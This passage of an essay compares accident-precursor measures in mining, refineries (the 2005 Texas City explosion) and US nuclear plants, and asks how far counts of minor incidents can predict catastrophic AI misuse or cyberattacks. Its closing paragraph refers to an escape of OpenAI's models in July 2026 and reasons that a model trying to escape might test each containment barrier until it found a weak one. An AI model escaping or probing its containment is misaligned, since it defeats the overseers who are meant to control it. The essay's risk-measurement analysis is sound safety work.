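| Handling material | under 2% | 46% | 34% | under 0.3% |

Handling material caused a third of lost-day injuries and almost half of disabling injuries, but hardly any deaths. Haulage caused a much larger share of deaths than of injuries. A mine that ranked hazards by the number of injuries they caused would therefore address material handling first, even though it rarely kills anyone.

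Yet injuries did predict deaths to some extent. Moore and colleagues infer that prediction doesn't require a common cause, and suggest that a mine's safety culture affects many hazards at once. This is probably the best argument the mining data offer for testing AI indicators on small harms. A model's general ability could similarly affect many AI hazards at once.

Moore and colleagues go further and expect efforts to reduce minor incidents to reduce deaths too, whether or not they share causes. Whether this happens depends on how the mine reduces minor incidents. Training people to notice danger may reduce both, but buying lifting equipment will reduce sprains without reducing haulage deaths. A measure can stop predicting an outcome once someone changes the measure directly, as with the heart drugs that suppressed extra beats without saving lives.

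### Minor injuries that could have killed

In the United States, the rate of recorded non-fatal injuries at work fell by 34 percent over a decade, while the death rate fell by only 12.5 percent. Over 15 years, the injury rate fell by 51 percent and the death rate by 25.5 percent. If the ratio of non-fatal injuries to deaths were fixed, both rates would have fallen by the same percentage. *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities* gives these figures and describes a study by seven multinational companies that had seen a similar pattern among their own workers.

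The companies, in industries from food service to ore mining, had about a million workers and contractors in total. They supplied incident data from 2008 and 2009, with written accounts of individual cases. The researchers judged whether each incident could realistically kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. On average, 21 percent of reported cases had this potential. Among injuries that were not serious, the share ranged from 10 percent at one company to 36 percent at another, so two companies with the same injury rate could have very different risks of death.

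Suppose a company has 1,000 injuries a year, 210 of which could have been fatal. If it halves the other 790, total injuries fall by nearly 40 percent, to 605, but the risk of death stays the same.

The researchers then compared the causes of 55 incidents that were or could have been serious with the causes of 35 that could not have been. Failures in life-saving rules, such as those for locking off machinery or working at height, caused 42 percent of the serious group and none of the others. Human factors unrelated to such rules caused 11 percent of the serious group and 74 percent of the others. In a separate analysis of 457 cases, all 47 injuries associated with controls such as those for machine guarding and confined-space entry were or could have been serious.

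Some of this contrast follows from the method. Someone who reads that a worker slipped on a scaffold will judge the incident potentially fatal because it happened at a height, so incidents judged potentially fatal will often involve heights. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions, classified 78 percent of the 457 cases correctly, but putting every case in the serious group would have been right 70 percent of the time. The study makes a good case for sorting minor injuries by how serious they could have been, but it didn't test whether the sorted injuries predict later deaths better than the unsorted total. It also deliberately excluded explosions and other accidents with several deaths.

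### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, explosions at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people, injured 180 and caused financial losses of more than $1.5 billion, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007). The financial losses alone are large enough to class the accident as a catastrophe.

Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid in it was 158 feet high, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. Relief valves opened, and the liquid shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off safely. Everyone who died was in or near trailers that BP had placed close to the unit for convenience.

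When BP's Texas City refinery exploded in 2005, refinery companies mostly judged safety by injuries to individual workers, such as slips and falls (CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*). At Texas City this gave a misleading picture of process safety, meaning how well a plant keeps dangerous materials contained and under control. The CSB found that most attention went to the injury rate while the management of process safety had serious deficiencies (ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety*, 2007). For example, non-slip boots may keep lowering a company's injury rate even while budget cuts leave its pressure valves in worse condition.

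OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, relied on the same surrogate outcome, concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. It carried out only one planned inspection of process safety at the refinery, in 1998, despite fatal accidents there from 1985 onwards (Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*). An indicator that covers only some dangers can therefore do harm by drawing attention away from the others.

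The CSB concluded that rates of recorded and lost-time injuries don't effectively predict a plant's risk of catastrophe. One explosion can't establish that as a general rule, because investigators studied Texas City *after* it exploded, and other refineries may have had low injury rates and excellent process safety. But the mechanism is convincing, since hardly anything that causes a slip on a refinery staircase can also overfill a tower. This also makes the finding compatible with the mining studies, because a badly run mine exposes individual workers to hazards that injure many and kill a few.

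Other warnings included 23 deaths at the refinery in the previous 30 years and a long history of releases and fires in the unit that exploded. After the disaster, the industry adopted a standard with four tiers of process safety indicators, two for public reporting and two for use within each plant. BP began to track leaks, fires, releases of flammable gas and overdue inspections. These are much closer to the causes of an explosion than a sprained ankle is. But large explosions are rare, so it will take a long time to measure how well these indicators predict them.

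### Scoring near misses at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) deals with the shortage of disasters differently. It scores precursors by how close they came to core damage, an accident in which the reactor's fuel is damaged. An expert committee recommended analysing precursors in 1978, and the NRC set up its programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the method.

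When something has gone wrong in operation, such as a loss of outside power, analysts take the failures that occurred as given. They then use a risk model of that particular plant to calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. In an invented example, a plant loses outside power while one of its two emergency generators is under repair. Core damage would require the other generator to fail, with a probability of 1 in 50, and all other means of cooling to fail as well, with a probability of 1 in 20. The event scores

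1/50 × 1/20 = 0.001

If equipment was broken but was not needed during that time, the score is the *increase* in the probability of core damage while it was broken. For example, a faulty pump might raise the risk from 1 to 5 in 100,000 a year. If the fault lasts three months, the score is a quarter of that yearly increase, or 1 in 100,000. An event generally counts as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it scores at least one in a thousand.

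In March 1975 an engineer at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to electrical cables. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems, and operators cooled it with other pumps. The NRC scores this event at 0.4, meaning it had about a 40% chance of ending in core damage. In July 2024 a reactor at the South Texas plant lost outside power, shut down automatically and started its emergency generators. That event scored 0.000004. The two events would carry equal weight in a simple count, although the fire was 100,000 times as likely to end in core damage.

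The NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them account for about 65 percent of the total risk (NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, 2025). As with cyber losses, a few extreme cases make up most of the total. If better maintenance had prevented half of the other 72 precursors, the count would have fallen by almost half but the risk by less than a fifth.

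The scores come from models, so they need checking too. A rough check is to add them up, since the sum of the probabilities is the expected number of accidents. The 49 significant precursors from 1973 to 2002 add up to about 1.0, with Browns Ferry and a 1978 event at the Rancho Seco plant accounting for 0.7 of that. American commercial plants had one accident with core damage in those years, at Three Mile Island. This agreement gives the scores some support, though weak, because one accident is compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the scores could be around 40 times too high or five times too low.

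The NRC can test parts of its models because pumps, valves and generators fail often enough to measure. In the earlier example of an attack on a power grid, an intrusion that had completed all the steps shared with ordinary extortion would score *q*, the probability of completing the rest. Nobody has a record of comparable attempts from which to estimate *q*. Scoring AI precursors would be an improvement because people would have to state their estimates of such probabilities openly, but those estimates would still be mostly expert judgement.

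### When attackers choose and adapt

Bellamy (2015), cited by Yorio and colleagues, analyzed 23,000 serious incidents and found that frequent, mild incidents helped explain the causes of severe ones only within the same category of hazard. AI-assisted intrusions partly share a category with attacks on infrastructure, but romance scams don't share one with biological weapons.

It also helped to record what could have happened. For intrusions, investigators could note how far the attacker got, which safeguards were left and why the attack stopped. The last is particularly important because an attack can end without a safeguard stopping it. An emergency generator that starts in time ends an accident, but a criminal who encrypts a utility's office computers and leaves with the ransom may have stopped only because they had what they wanted. A low score could be correct for that criminal but would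 badly understate the danger from a military unit with the same access.

The mining studies depended on compulsory reports, a measure of exposure in hours worked, and mines that researchers could follow for years. Researchers studying AI misuse lack adequate equivalents of all three. Better laws could fix much of the reporting problem, but researchers still would not know how many attacks criminals attempt, and the technology would keep changing while they studied it.

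Checking the forecasts also requires enough major events. There are none for AI, but there are some for cyberattacks in general. Researchers could follow organisations as Yorio and Moore followed mines, and test whether those with more minor intrusions are more likely to suffer an extreme loss the next year. But the Cyentia Institute's 103 extreme events are far fewer than the 668 fatal mine-years. With so few events, an odds ratio of 1.37 would have a margin of error from roughly 0.7 to 2.8, so the study would probably detect only a strong relationship. It would still be the most direct test of the severity ladder for cyberattacks, even if it could not show how AI changes the relationship.

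None of these accident records shows what happens when someone is trying to cause a disaster. The NRC leaves security-related reports out of its scoring. Its models calculate how often faults coincide by chance, but an attacker can wait until they do. Suppose two safeguards are each out of order 1 percent of the time, independently and for a day at a time. A fault at a random moment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening while both are out of order. An attacker who can watch them for a year has about a 7 percent chance of seeing both out of order at once, which is 700 times as high.

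Attackers also respond to repairs, unlike the rock in a mine roof. If small companies close the weakness that most criminals use, some criminals will give up, but others will find a different weakness or move to larger targets. The number of minor incidents could then fall while the risk of a major one rises. Skilled attackers may also avoid causing minor incidents by entering a network and waiting quietly until someone orders them to use their access.

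Small attacks can occasionally be more informative because attackers adapt. Criminals copy methods that work, so a new technique used against a few small firms may be an early sign of attacks on larger targets. This is some reason to watch for new methods in minor incidents, even if the number of incidents is weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

Accidents with AI systems are closer to the nuclear case, because there may be no hostile person choosing the next step. After the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026, for example, engineers could list which barriers failed and which held, and estimate how likely the remaining ones were to fail. That would work less well if a model were trying to escape, since it might try each barrier until it found a weak one.
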